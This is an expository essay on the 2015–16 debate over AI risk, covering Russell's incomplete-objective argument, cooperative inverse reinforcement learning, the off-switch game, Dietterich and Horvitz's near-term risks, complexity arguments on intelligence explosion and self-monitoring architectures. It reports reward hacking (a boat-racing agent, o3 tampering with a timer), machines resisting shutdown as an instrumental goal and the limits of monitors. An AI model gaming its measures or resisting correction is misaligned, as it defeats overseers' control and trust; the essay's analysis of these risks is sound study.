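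3. If the function omits something people care about, a machine that maximises the function will often push the omitted thing to an extreme.
4. A sufficiently capable machine will also protect its own existence and acquire physical and computing resources, because these help it to complete its task.

If all four hold, making machines more capable without improving their objectives makes matters worse, and Russell thought the effect on humanity could be irreversible.

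Russell stressed that the first premise describes the ordinary, public goal of AI research, on which the world was then spending billions of dollars a year. A sceptic can deny this premise by predicting that progress will stall, but AI researchers who expect their field to succeed can reject the argument only by finding a mistake in one of the other three.

The reply also bears on Lanier's point about actuators, because Russell had in mind a decision maker connected through the internet to billions of screens and most of the world's infrastructure. Lanier was right that restricting dangerous devices helps no matter who is directing them, but screens and power grids are much harder to restrict than assassination drones.

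### An illustration of the third premise

Russell stated the third premise mathematically. If a system optimises a function of n variables and its objective depends on only k of them, it will often set the others to extreme values. He compared the result to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

An invented, highly simplified example shows how this happens. A controller sets how much water, w, to pump to a farm from a reservoir that holds 100 units and also supplies a village. The designers program it to maximise the crop yield, which is 10√w. They forget the village, which loses one unit of value for each unit of water the farm takes. The true value of pumping w units is therefore 10√w − w.

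The yield rises with every extra unit of water, so the controller pumps all 100. The yield is then 100, but the village also loses 100, so the true value is 0. The true value is highest at w = 25, where one more unit of water would add as much to the yield as it takes from the village (5/√w = 1). The yield there is 50 and the village loses 25, so the true value is 25.

The next table shows what happens as the pump becomes more powerful. The last row assumes a larger reservoir.

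| Most water the pump can move | Water the controller takes | Crop yield | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 20 | 16 |
| 25 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 64 | 64 | 80 | 16 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 400 | 400 | 200 | −200 |

Up to 25 units, a stronger pump raises the true value, because the farm gains more than the village loses. Beyond 25 units, each upgrade still raises the yield, which the designers measure, but lowers the true value. Designers who had tested only small pumps would have seen every upgrade bring an improvement and had no warning of this change.

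A small omission can also be harmless at one level of ability and serious at another. Suppose the village loses only 0.1 for each unit of water pumped. Pumping all 100 units is then the right decision, with a true value of 90. But a controller that could pump 10,000 units would pump them all, bringing the true value back to 0. Stopping at 2,500 units would have given a true value of 250.

The controller drains the reservoir only because water helps crops. If the village cared about something that didn't affect the yield, such as the colour of the pump house, the controller would have no reason to touch it. This is why the word "often" in Russell's third premise matters, and why he needs the fourth. A weak machine can use only a few things, so it leaves most of the world alone. If a very capable machine can use almost any matter, energy or computing power, then there is little that people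 can safely leave out of its objective.

### Essay, interview and debate in 2015

Russell next made the argument in a January 2015 essay answering Edge's annual question. He accused AI researchers of overlooking that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions." He said the decisions of the machine in the paperclip example would be "just plain dumb" even if it invented incredible technologies to turn everything within reach into paperclips.

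Russell traced the oversight to a habit in AI, economics, statistics and operations research of treating the utility function as given from outside. If the outcome is bad, researchers say the decisions were excellent and the function was wrong. He asked why this was not the AI system's fault, since people expect one another to learn what is desirable as well as how the world works. This suggested a remedy in which finding out the objective is part of the machine's task.

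Russell gave a longer version of the argument in an interview in San Antonio in March 2015, where he was lecturing at a meeting of the American Physical Society. Quanta Magazine published the interview on 21 April as *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*. In it, he called value alignment the most convincing reason to worry about an intelligence explosion. He gave the example of a domestic robot that finds no food in the fridge, sees that the children are hungry and puts the cat in the oven. He thought one or two incidents like this would stop people buying such robots, so there was a huge economic incentive to get values right.

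Companies have a real incentive to fix mistakes that customers can see and survive. A company whose robot cooks a cat loses sales and corrects the robot. In the irrigation example, customers would not have caught the problem while the pump was small, because the product was working well.

When the interviewer asked what Russell meant by wanting AI that is "provably aligned" with human values, he admitted that the phrase was deliberately provocative, since human values might always remain somewhat mysterious. He hoped that a machine that had "got the basics right" could be shown to be incapable of serious harm, even if it misunderstood a few details. This is in tension with his third premise, that a strong optimiser pushes details to extremes. He told Quanta Magazine that he did not know whether more intelligent systems would need ever more accurate value functions, and in the Edge essay he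 wrote that nobody yet understood how far greater ability magnifies small errors. The claim that more ability makes matters worse is therefore well supported for large omissions but was, by his own account, unsettled for small ones.

Russell also discussed the limits of what anyone could prove about an AI system. He thought it would be relatively easy to prove that DQN, a DeepMind program that had learned to play Atari video games, would never change its goal of raising the score, because it could act only inside the game. A machine with a robot arm could reach the console and alter the score display directly, which researchers call wire-heading, and this is harder to rule out. He saw some promise in the way engineers verify air traffic control software. They assume very conservative limits on how aircraft can move, and their theorems hold as long as real aircraft stay within them. But Alan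 Turing had shown that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever finish running. If an AI system could rewrite itself into any other program, no proof could cover all the results, and Russell said little was known about how far real experience would change such a system.

On 30 June 2015, Russell made the argument to a policy audience in Washington, on a five-person panel at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. He criticised his field for lacking a plan, saying that success would take humanity over the cliff, "but we kind of hope we'll run out of gas" first, according to CIO's *Will A.I. drive the human race off a cliff* (2015). He added that any threat would be of people's own making. "We choose what it's going to be," he said, as quoted in FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?*

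Two of the panellists doubted that the danger was close. Manuela Veloso, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, said that if robots played football very well by 2050, they would still not know how to scramble eggs or speak languages. This challenges the first premise, because a machine that is good at only one thing has few ways to do harm. Her examples were physical robots, but the language models of the 2020s count against her expectation, since a single model can translate, write programs and explain how to scramble eggs. Robert Atkinson, ITIF's president, expected "incredibly intelligent machines but not intentionality" for a very long time.

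Atkinson also warned that talk of doomsday scenarios could dry up research funds or cause a backlash that halted progress, according to ITIF's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015). The speakers' estimates of when superhuman machines might arrive ranged from 5 to 150 years. They generally agreed that researchers should work on making machines perform as designed, but disagreed about how urgent that work was.

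### Learning the objective from people

Russell's remedy dates back to a sabbatical in Paris between 2012 and 2014. He told Bomke (2026), in *It's time to get rid of the CEO*, that he began to think seriously then about how people would stay in control. According to Pocketmags' *AI and Uncertainty*, the idea came to him on the Paris Metro one winter evening in 2014, while he was listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei* on his way to a choir rehearsal. He thought that AI ought to support moments like this one, which no designer would think to list in an objective and few could describe.

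Russell started from inverse reinforcement learning, a method he had helped to found in the late 1990s. It starts with observed behaviour and looks for the reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward. For example, a household robot that watches its owner get out of bed, grind coffee beans and steam milk should conclude that this person values coffee highly in the morning.

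Behaviour alone rarely identifies a person's reward function, because many different functions can explain the same actions. A function that gives every outcome the same score is consistent with any behaviour. Inferring values from behaviour therefore requires further assumptions about which functions are plausible and how rationally people act. In his Edge essay, Russell described people as inconsistent, irrational and weak-willed. He was still optimistic, partly because books, films and direct observation provide an enormous amount of information about what people do and what others think of it. He also proposed that the machine avoid risks and begin with very broad assumptions about what people might value, so that it would consult them at length before doing anything serious.

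By June 2016 he had reduced the proposal to three principles, which he offered to general readers in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*:

- The machine's only purpose is to realise human values as far as possible, and it has no innate wish to protect itself.
- The machine is uncertain at first about what those values are, and may never become completely certain.
- The machine learns about the values by observing the choices people make.

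In the irrigation example, the controller gains by asking the village about its objective only if it is uncertain what that objective is. Suppose it thinks each unit of water is equally likely to cost the village 0 or 2. If it has to act at once, its best choice is to use the average cost of 1 and pump 25 units, for an expected value of 25. If it can ask first, it pumps 100 units when the cost is 0, for a value of 100, and 6.25 units when the cost is 2, for a value of 12.5. The average is 56.25, so asking adds 31.25, which is more than the entire expected value of acting at once.

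### The cooperative version

The same month, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell wrote with three others at Berkeley, gave these principles a mathematical form. The paper starts from two defects in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot infers a person's reward function by watching them. First, a robot that adopts its owner's reward function as its own will want coffee for itself, when the owner wants it to make coffee for people. Second, a robot that only watches will learn slowly, because someone making coffee efficiently is not trying to teach. The robot would learn more if the person showed it where the spare beans are, or if it could ask about the button with the steam symbol.

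They therefore described the problem as a game between a human and a robot. The human knows the reward function, represented by a parameter θ, while the robot knows only how probable each value of θ is. Each sees the other's actions, and both receive the same reward, which depends on the human's θ. The human teaches and the robot learns because this increases their shared reward, not because either has been instructed to.

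In one example from the paper, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. The human values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The human goes first and can make two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, the human very slightly prefers staples and, acting alone, would make two of them. A robot that took this for ordinary expert behaviour would infer a preference for staples and make 90 more. The 92 staples would be worth 92 × 0.51, or about 46.9.

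If the human makes one of each instead, the first move is worth 0.02 less, but the robot infers that the human values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, which brings the total to 51. Giving up that small amount to send a clearer signal is worthwhile whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. A robot designed on the assumption that people always demonstrate the best action will therefore misread people who are trying to help it.

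Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested the idea on a simulated robot moving around a grid, with 500 randomly chosen reward functions in each condition. On every measure they used, the robot learned more from demonstrations that the simulated human had designed to be informative than from demonstrations of the best route. It did best when it expected the human to be fairly but not perfectly rational. No real people took part, so the experiment tests the reasoning but not whether actual users teach this way.

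The model is also much simpler than the problem in Russell's essays. It has one human, who knows their own values exactly and whose values never change. The best pair of strategies assumes that both players can agree on it in advance, which the authors called "clearly infeasible in reality". They proved that finding such a pair is much easier than solving cooperative games in general, but it remained hard. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) still described solving these games as "thus far" intractable, and offered a faster method that uses the human's full knowledge of the reward.

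### "It would understand what we meant"

Russell's distinction in the Edge essay implies that a machine could know what people want and still pursue a different objective. That knowledge is part of the machine's picture of the world, and a better picture makes it better at pursuing whatever objective it has, without changing the objective. This is a reply to many people's first reaction to the paperclip story, that a machine clever enough to take over the world would be clever enough to know that nobody wanted this. The irrigation controller could read every letter of complaint from the village and predict the next one accurately, and it would still pump 100 units because that produces the highest yield.

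Russell's own argument relies on part of this objection. In Scientific American he argued that designing algorithms to understand the written and filmed record of human life is much easier than designing a superintelligent machine. If so, the information about human values will be available in time, and designers need to build machines whose objective is to act on it. The remaining disagreement is whether designers will do this by default. A critic can say they will, because nobody wants to buy a machine that misunderstands its instructions. Russell answered that the field's standard methods still took the objective as given in 2016.

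### "Machines have no drives"

Atkinson's remark about intentionality is an example of a common criticism, that people fear machines because they imagine them with animal instincts. On this view, a computer has no reason to want to survive because it did not evolve. Russell agreed that computers have no survival instinct but considered this irrelevant, because a machine has to keep running to achieve its objective. The research agenda had given the same reason in its passage on shutdown. In Scientific American, Russell used the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which it cannot do if it is dead.

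Omohundro called subgoals such as avoiding shutdown "rational drives" in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), the collection that included Russell's essay. Russell later used the same reasoning against Isaac Asimov's third law of robotics, which tells a robot to protect itself. In the podcast interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, he called this law strictly unnecessary because a machine with any purpose already has a reason to avoid destruction.

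This argument applies only to a machine that represents its own future and plans around it. DQN did not resist being unplugged, because nothing in its environment represented a plug. The objection is sound for most of the systems of 2015, but it weakens as machines gain a wider range of actions and a better understanding of their own situation, both of which engineers were trying to give them.

### "Just switch it off"

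In Scientific American, Russell dismissed the suggestion that people could simply turn off a dangerous machine: "as if superintelligent machines are too stupid to think of that possibility". He also rejected the idea of sealing the machine behind a firewall and using it only to answer questions, because nobody had yet built a firewall that was secure against ordinary humans.

Russell replied that a machine built on his three principles would have a reason to let people switch it off. Its purpose would be to serve human values, but it would be uncertain about what they are. If a person reached for the switch, that would be evidence that the machine was about to do something bad, so keeping the switch working would serve its purpose. Russell's group formalized this argument in *The Off-Switch Game*, released in November 2016.

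In an example with invented numbers, a robot is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 to its owner. Acting at once has an expected value of 1, and switching itself off has a value of 0. The robot waits for the owner to decide, because waiting has an expected value of 5 if the owner allows the action when it is good and switches the robot off when it is bad.

But owners make mistakes. If the owner makes the wrong decision with probability p, waiting is worth 5 − 9p, which is better than acting at once as long as p is below about 44 per cent. If the robot is instead 99 per cent sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9.82, and waiting is better only if the owner errs less than about 0.8 per cent of the time, which few people manage. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a robot that is very certain of what a human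 wants, and knows the human to be irrational, has less incentive to let the human switch it off.

A robot that learns well becomes more certain over time, so it has less reason to defer. This is harmless if the robot is right, but dangerous if it is confident and mistaken, which can happen if the possibilities it considered never included the true reward function. For example, a controller that is uncertain about the value of different crops, but has no concept of a village, can ask any number of questions about crops and still drain the reservoir. Broad initial assumptions, which Russell had recommended, reduce this risk, but they require the designer to list enough possible objectives. This is easier than writing one complete objective, but the original difficulty remains.

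People also asked Russell whose values the machine would have. In the Scientific American article he granted that people's values conflict and that some people are "just plain evil". Later, in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he complained that critics thought he wanted to install a single value system of his own. By "value" he meant only how desirable a person finds something, "anything from pizza to paradise", and the machine would learn this separately for each person. That answers the charge of imposing his own morality, but it doesn't provide the rule a machine acting for several people would need to weigh their preferences against each other.

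### The Center for Human-Compatible AI and Russell's later views

On 29 August 2016 the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) announced a founding grant of $5,555,550 over five years from Open Philanthropy. The center's stated aim was to ensure that AI systems benefit humans. Russell, who led it, wanted "cast-iron formal proofs, not just good intentions". Those who joined him included Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, his co-authors on the cooperative game paper, and Selman, who had co-chaired the sceptical AAAI panel of 2008–09. Their proposed topics included how to learn values from text and video, and how to define a value function when terms like "health" and "death" are only partly defined.

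Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) explains why the funder supported Russell. It knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was more focused on reducing the risks of advanced AI, which suggests how unusual he was among his peers. Besides his grant from the Future of Life Institute, Russell already had about $280,000 from the American defence research agency DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust. Open Philanthropy gave only a 50 per cent chance that after two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation in the field. It later renewed its support with a grant of $11,955,246 over five years.

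Russell was still the centre's director in 2026, according to *Stuart Russell*, DLD's speaker page for a conference in Munich that January. He told Bomke there that he disliked the label "sceptic", saying that someone who makes sure nuclear reactors do not explode is not a sceptic about nuclear energy. His 2014 comment had made a similar comparison, to the containment of nuclear fusion.

His view of what governments should do has hardened. In 2014 he wrote that nobody in the field was calling for regulation of basic research, which he considered infeasible and misdirected. In Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), he said that artificial general intelligence, roughly what this account calls human-level AI, should not exist until there is a way to make it safe that convinces scientists and that the public broadly accepts. Companies would have to prove that their systems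 were safe and useful to people, although he conceded that "safe" is much harder to define for AI than for an aircraft. These demands concern companies building the most powerful systems, so they do not strictly contradict what he wrote about basic research, but in 2014 he had wanted the field to reform itself.

In February 2026 Russell told AFP that the heads of the leading AI companies understood the danger and felt trapped by pressure from investors (Gairola, 2026, *Stuart Russell Says AI Could Turn Humans 'Into Less Than A Human*). He accused governments of letting private companies play "Russian roulette" with everyone on earth (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). By June he was warning that humanity was losing control of the technology (*KI-Experte Russell warnt vor Auslöschung der Menschheit*, 2026).

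Russell still advocates the same technical remedy. Air Mail undersold its difficulty in an introduction to him, calling it a "relatively straightforward change in approach". Companies that train chatbots on people's ratings have adopted one part of the proposal, learning preferences from people. But they usually turn the ratings into a single estimated reward and train the model to score highly on it. This removes the uncertainty that was supposed to make the machine defer.

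Working systems have provided many examples of the third premise. In December 2016 OpenAI described a program it had trained on a boat-racing video game, in which players earn points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely and hit the same three targets. It never finished the race but outscored human players by about 20 per cent. In June 2025 the evaluation group METR reported similar behaviour in o3, an OpenAI model that could write and run software. When METR asked o3 to make a program run faster, the model sometimes tampered with the timer. METR then asked it ten times whether the user had intended this, and it answered no every time.

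The ten answers are evidence against the hope that a machine intelligent enough to know what people meant will do it. METR also found that how often the model cheated varied with the task. It cheated in about 30 per cent of its attempts at one set of research problems, where it could read the code that scored it, and in fewer than 1 per cent of its attempts at a larger and more general set.

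## Dietterich and Horvitz on loss of control and near-term risks

Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz signed the open letter directly after Russell. They shared much of his account of how machines go wrong but expected far milder consequences. They published their view in 2015, first as a short statement in January and then as *Rise of Concerns About AI* in October. The October article is less dismissive of worried people but also less strict in one respect.

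### From January to October 2015

Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) published *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* on 26 January, during AAAI's winter conference in Austin, Texas. The statement began with AI that people already used, such as route planners and search engines, and treated talk of superintelligence as an example of the "new anxieties" that new technology naturally brings. Further on, they wrote that "AI doomsday scenarios belong more in the realm of science fiction".

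In March, an Oregon State University press release, *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy* (Stauth, 2015), repeated the contrast. It reported that Dietterich considered the idea of self-aware machines trying to exterminate humans "more science fiction than scientific fact". A BBC story from January had a blunter headline, *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief*, but it was about a separate video that Horvitz had recorded on winning an AAAI prize. In the video he said of a loss of control, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." He expected people to be "very proactive" in how they put AI to use, so his optimism depended on precautions.

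The science-fiction line alone gives a lopsided idea of the January statement. In the same paragraph, Dietterich and Horvitz wrote that there was still "a great deal of work to do" on the risks of relying on AI. They named three: programming errors, cyberattacks and the "Sorcerer's Apprentice", their name for machines that follow instructions too literally. Stauth did report this side of Dietterich's view. Dietterich thought the biggest risk was that the algorithms "may not always work", and he welcomed Musk's $10 million as support for a subject that was getting "long-overdue attention".

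Dietterich and Horvitz dropped the science-fiction line from their October article in Communications of the ACM. They observed that the warnings came "mostly from outside of computer science", cited Bostrom and Good, and gave a technical reason, which readers can check, for doubting an intelligence explosion. They kept the three risks and added two more, shared autonomy and socioeconomic effects.

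They also relaxed their rule about when to deploy AI, which mostly became a goal for research. In January they had written that AI must not control potentially dangerous systems "until we can provide a high degree of assurance" that it will behave safely. In October they asked researchers to "work to ensure" safe behaviour, and the only firm precondition they kept was resistance to large-scale cyberattacks.

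### Bugs, attacks, handovers and wages

Most of the October article concerns harm from systems already in use or close to it. Four of its five risks match the four parts of the research agenda, which Dietterich and Horvitz had both given feedback on. Bugs correspond to verification, cyberattacks to security, the Sorcerer's Apprentice to validity, and shared autonomy to control.

Ordinary programming errors had already caused deaths and enormous costs. Engineers keep such errors rare in autopilots and spacecraft by carefully testing and validating the software, and Dietterich and Horvitz wanted similar practices for AI. They saw two extra difficulties. Engineers have less to inspect in a machine-learning system because nobody writes its rules line by line, and a self-driving car or home robot will meet situations its designers never considered.

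AI systems are as open to cyberattack as any other software, and they also offer attackers new targets. An attacker could tamper with the data a system learns from, or with the preferences and trade-offs in its utility model. For instance, lowering the weight a self-driving car gives to safety could make it reckless without any other change to its program. AI can also help defenders by learning to recognise malware or detecting abnormal behaviour inside a system.

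Shared autonomy means that a person and a machine take turns in control. The handover is dangerous because a person who has not been paying close attention doesn't know the situation well enough to make good decisions. A footnote in the print version of Communications of the ACM refers to China Airlines Flight 006. In 1985 the captain of this Boeing 747 switched off the autopilot while it was compensating for a failed engine. The aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew regained control. Dietterich and Horvitz suggested that a better system would predict when it would need a human and tell that person in advance what they needed to know.

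The socioeconomic risk exists even when AI systems work as intended. Dietterich and Horvitz thought AI-based automation was at least partly responsible for the growing gap between output per person and the median wage. In a video that Communications of the ACM released with the article, Dietterich asked whether a very small part of the population would control these systems and take all the profit. He and Horvitz regarded this as a matter for economists and policymakers as much as for computer scientists.

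### The drive to the airport

Of the risks Dietterich and Horvitz discuss, the Sorcerer's Apprentice is the most closely connected to the long-term debate. It is named after the old story in which an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. In their example in Communications of the ACM, a passenger tells a self-driving car to "get us to the airport as quickly as possible!" and the car might drive at 125 miles per hour, endangering pedestrians and other drivers. The passenger wants to arrive quickly, but not by putting people in danger, and the instruction leaves out that condition.

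Dietterich and Horvitz then conceded a large point to the other side. They wrote that many of the dystopian scenarios about superintelligence "are variations on this theme" of people failing to instruct a machine correctly. Russell's argument about incomplete objectives starts from the same failure. All three therefore accepted that machines might pursue the wrong thing, but Russell disagreed with the other two about how bad the result could be and how hard it would be to prevent.

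They added that this was "not a new problem" and proposed solving it through the machine's design. The machine should work out what people intend and check whether most people would consider the requested behaviour "normal" or "reasonable". It should also know when to stop and ask for directions, and always be open to feedback. This is close to Russell's remedy, a machine that is uncertain about what people want and has a reason to ask.

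The proposal suits cars well. Millions of people drive to airports every day, so there is plenty of evidence of what is normal, and a frightened passenger can tell the car to slow down. The proposal is less convincing for the machines in the dystopian scenarios. If a machine devises a financial strategy or a chemical process that no human has thought of, there is no normal version to compare it with. Dietterich and Horvitz also did not discuss the research agenda's point that a system pursuing a goal may have a reason to avoid correction. They said that a machine must be open to feedback, but a designer still has to give it an objective that leads it to accept feedback even when the feedback interferes with its task.

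### The argument from computational complexity

Dietterich and Horvitz explained in a single sentence why they doubted an intelligence explosion, in which a machine designs ever more intelligent versions of itself. They wrote in Communications of the ACM that this process "runs counter" to what researchers know about how computational complexity limits learning and reasoning. They cited no work on complexity and acknowledged that nobody had explored the possibility formally in any depth.

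Computational complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets larger. A standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some combination of true and false values for a logical formula's n variables makes the formula true. The obvious method is to try all 2ⁿ combinations. A computer that checks a billion of them per second needs about 13 days for 50 variables and about 37 years for 60. A computer 1,000 times as fast needs about 13 days for 60 variables and about 37 years for 70. Satisfiability is NP-complete, which means a fast method for every case of it would give a fast method for a huge family of other problems, including many in planning and reasoning. Most theorists believe no such method exists.

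If designing a more intelligent machine is a problem of this kind, a machine 1,000 times as productive as its designers would get only ten variables further than they did, and each new generation would struggle to add much to the last. Like Dietterich and Horvitz, Michael Littman of Brown University reasoned this way. In January 2015, he cited the NP-completeness of problems associated with human intelligence as an argument against "runaway intelligence", as reported by Polhemus (2015) in *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science*.

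The longer version of the case came from Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, did not deny that machines would surpass people, and predicted that they would do so within 30 or 40 years. He denied only that a machine's intelligence would then grow exponentially by redesigning itself. He had six reasons:

- Speed is not intelligence. A dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess.
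- Human intelligence is nothing special, so there is no reason to expect a sudden change when machines pass it.
- Being good at a task is different from being good at improving. Deep learning had produced much better speech recognition, but better speech recognition had not improved deep learning.
- Returns may diminish. If each improvement is half the size of the one before, the machine's intelligence will never more than double.
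- Intelligence may have limits, some of them physical, and they need not lie far above the human level.
- Even exponential growth in performance cannot keep up with a problem whose cost grows faster still, and no growth at all will solve an undecidable problem.

Walsh gave only one paragraph to the last reason, computational complexity, and partly undermined it. He granted that much of the theory concerns the worst case, whereas AI relies on heuristics, rules of thumb that often work well on problems that are intractable in theory. He answered that heuristics have limits too, and that even a superhuman machine could not solve some kinds of problem well. This is true, but it leaves open where those problems lie and whether a machine would need to solve them to become far more capable than people.

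### Why worst cases do not stop machines near human level

A worst-case result means that no method is fast on every possible instance of a problem, but some method may still be fast on nearly all the instances that anyone cares about. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is a hard problem, yet programs have found the exact answer for a set of 85,900 cities. For a world tour of 1,904,711 cities, they had come within 0.0474 per cent of the best possible route by 2007. Both examples come from *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an online essay that disputes the argument premise by premise.

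Dietterich, who had helped make the complexity argument, also provided some of the best evidence against it. In his presidential address to AAAI, *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (printed as Dietterich, 2017), he reported that the size of satisfiability problem that programs could solve in a fixed time had grown 1,000-fold between 1998 and 2010. If the programs had tried every combination of values, the faster computers of those twelve years would have let them handle only about six more variables. The improvement came from many new algorithms. Dietterich also noted that the size of poker game that programs could handle correctly had grown by eight orders of magnitude between 2003 and 2014, of which better hardware accounted for three. The other five, a factor of 100,000, came from better ideas, and a machine good at research might also come up with such ideas.

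These gains came on problems with structure that a clever program can exploit. Machines still have no hope of solving a satisfiability problem that encodes a good cipher, but neither do people, because complexity results apply to brains as much as to computers. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson made this point in a passage reproduced in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. He argued that robots could defeat humanity without solving every hard problem efficiently, since they would only need better imperfect heuristics than those people got from evolution. Anyone who thinks complexity theory stops machines near human level must explain why the barrier should be there, when it didn't stop humans from outdoing chimpanzees.

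A more recent argument from complexity theory had a similar problem. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) replies to researchers who claimed to have proved that learning humanlike intelligence from data is intractable. If their proof were sound, it would also prove that no program can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection. By Dietterich's figures, the error rate on that task fell from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 6.7 per cent in 2014.

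None of this makes an intelligence explosion likely, but it shifts the question from what machines can ever do to how quickly the difficulty of designing better ones rises. The writer Ramez Naam gave a numerical example, also quoted in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. If the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, a machine twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design only a machine 70 per cent as intelligent as itself (√2 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.7).

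Naam's figure depends on how long the machine has to design its successor. Suppose a mind of intelligence x takes x² units of work to design, and a team of intelligence 1 does one unit a year. The team needs four years to design a machine of intelligence 2. In one year, that machine does 2 units of work, enough to design a successor of intelligence 1.4, as Naam calculated. In four years, the time its own designers had, it does 8 units, enough for a successor of intelligence 2.8. The next table gives the time each doubling takes under this assumption and under two that make design easier, with every generation starting from scratch on the same number of computers.

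| Work needed to design a mind of intelligence x | From 1 to 2 | From 2 to 4 | From 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 4 years | 8 years | 16 years |
| x | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| √x | 1.4 years | 1 year | 0.7 years |

If the work rises with the square of intelligence, each doubling takes twice as long as the last and there is no explosion, but the machines still reach eight times the team's intelligence after 28 years. If the work rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is exponential. If it rises with the square root, the doublings keep getting faster, and in theory infinitely many fit into less than five years. People have to find the true relationship by measuring AI research, and can't derive it from complexity theory.

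Current work on intelligence explosions mostly concerns this relationship. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, showed that growth towards infinity in a finite time is possible only if the time between generations shrinks rapidly towards zero. Training runs and experiments take time, so he expected such growth to end once developers could no longer shorten the cycle. The main objection today to the idea that AI can speed up its own development without limit is that testing new ideas in experiments takes a great deal of computing power, which cleverer researchers cannot replace. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains this argument.

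*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, separates two claims that people often confuse: that a system can improve itself repeatedly, and that it can do so without limit. According to *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), gains over a few generations do not establish lasting acceleration.

Some of Walsh's other reasons have held up better than the one about complexity. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who had made similar arguments, thought the difference between doing a task and improving at it was probably the strongest objection. In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), he answered the point about diminishing returns by observing that ever-smaller gains can still add up without limit, as 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … does. But that series needs 12,367 terms to pass 10, so it shows that diminishing returns need not impose a limit, but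 gives no reason to expect fast progress. Walsh's remark that deep learning had not improved itself is now out of date. Ord lists cases in which AI has found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, helped to write the code of new AI systems, and run experiments to improve them.

Dietterich and Horvitz therefore overstated what complexity theory shows. It rules out a machine that can solve every problem, but it still allows for one that is far better than people at research, persuasion or strategy.

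### "Significant jumps" and the case for study

Dietterich and Horvitz partly conceded this in their next sentence, writing in Communications of the ACM that self-design and optimisation "might still lead to significant jumps in competencies". They did not say how large these jumps might be. A jump could threaten human control without being part of an intelligence explosion. One step from somewhat below human ability to well above it could leave people with a machine they had not prepared for, even if the next step took decades.

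Dietterich was firmer in the video for Communications of the ACM. He saw no reason to expect a threshold, and thought people had misapplied the metaphor of a nuclear chain reaction by imagining that enough "smartonium" in one place would set off an explosion of intelligence. This is a fair criticism of anyone who assumes a threshold without arguing for it, but Good's argument does not need a sharp threshold because it relies on gradual improvement in the ability to design machines.

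Dietterich and Horvitz also described the danger of connecting an autonomous system to equipment that synthesises biological molecules, to large parts of the financial markets or to weapons. Without careful oversight and failsafes, they wrote, such a system "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks". Lanier made the same point about actuators, and it depends less on forecasts than the rest of what Dietterich and Horvitz wrote about control.

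Dietterich and Horvitz wrote that computer scientists must keep investigating a possible loss of control "via any pathway", "even if we judge" the danger to be "very small and far in the future". The words "even if we judge" can introduce either an opinion or a supposition, but the rest of the article suggests that they did hold this opinion. They saw "surprisingly little progress" towards general intelligence, and they asked colleagues to concentrate on the near-term risks.

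Dietterich and Horvitz wanted the research anyway, including on "even temporary" losses of control. They cited the AAAI panel of 2008–09 and the hundred-year study that Horvitz had founded as models. If the research found a significant risk, they wrote, the field would have to adopt safety practices to remove or reduce it. They gave no probability and did not say what finding would count as significant, so it is unclear how much evidence would have changed their minds.

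### Systems that watch themselves

The most concrete technical proposal in Communications of the ACM was for "self-monitoring architectures". A second process would continually observe the main system's behavior, check that it is consistent with the designer's core intentions, and raise an alarm or step in if it is not. Robotics researchers were already building such monitors to check software while it ran.

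In the airport example, a monitor could enforce the speed limit whatever the main system had inferred about the passenger's wishes. This works because a designer can often name a few things a machine must never do without being able to specify everything it should do. But a monitor that checks only speed would miss a car that drives through a park within the limit, and one that checks "core intentions" needs a description of them, which brings back the problem of validity. By 2026 AI developers routinely used automated monitors on their most capable systems, but the monitors still missed things and could not guarantee safe behaviour.

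### Dietterich's presidential address

Dietterich argued in his 2016 address as AAAI president that AI was not yet robust enough for the uses that companies and governments were planning, such as surgery, trading, weapons and running the power grid. He favoured a treaty banning autonomous weapons.

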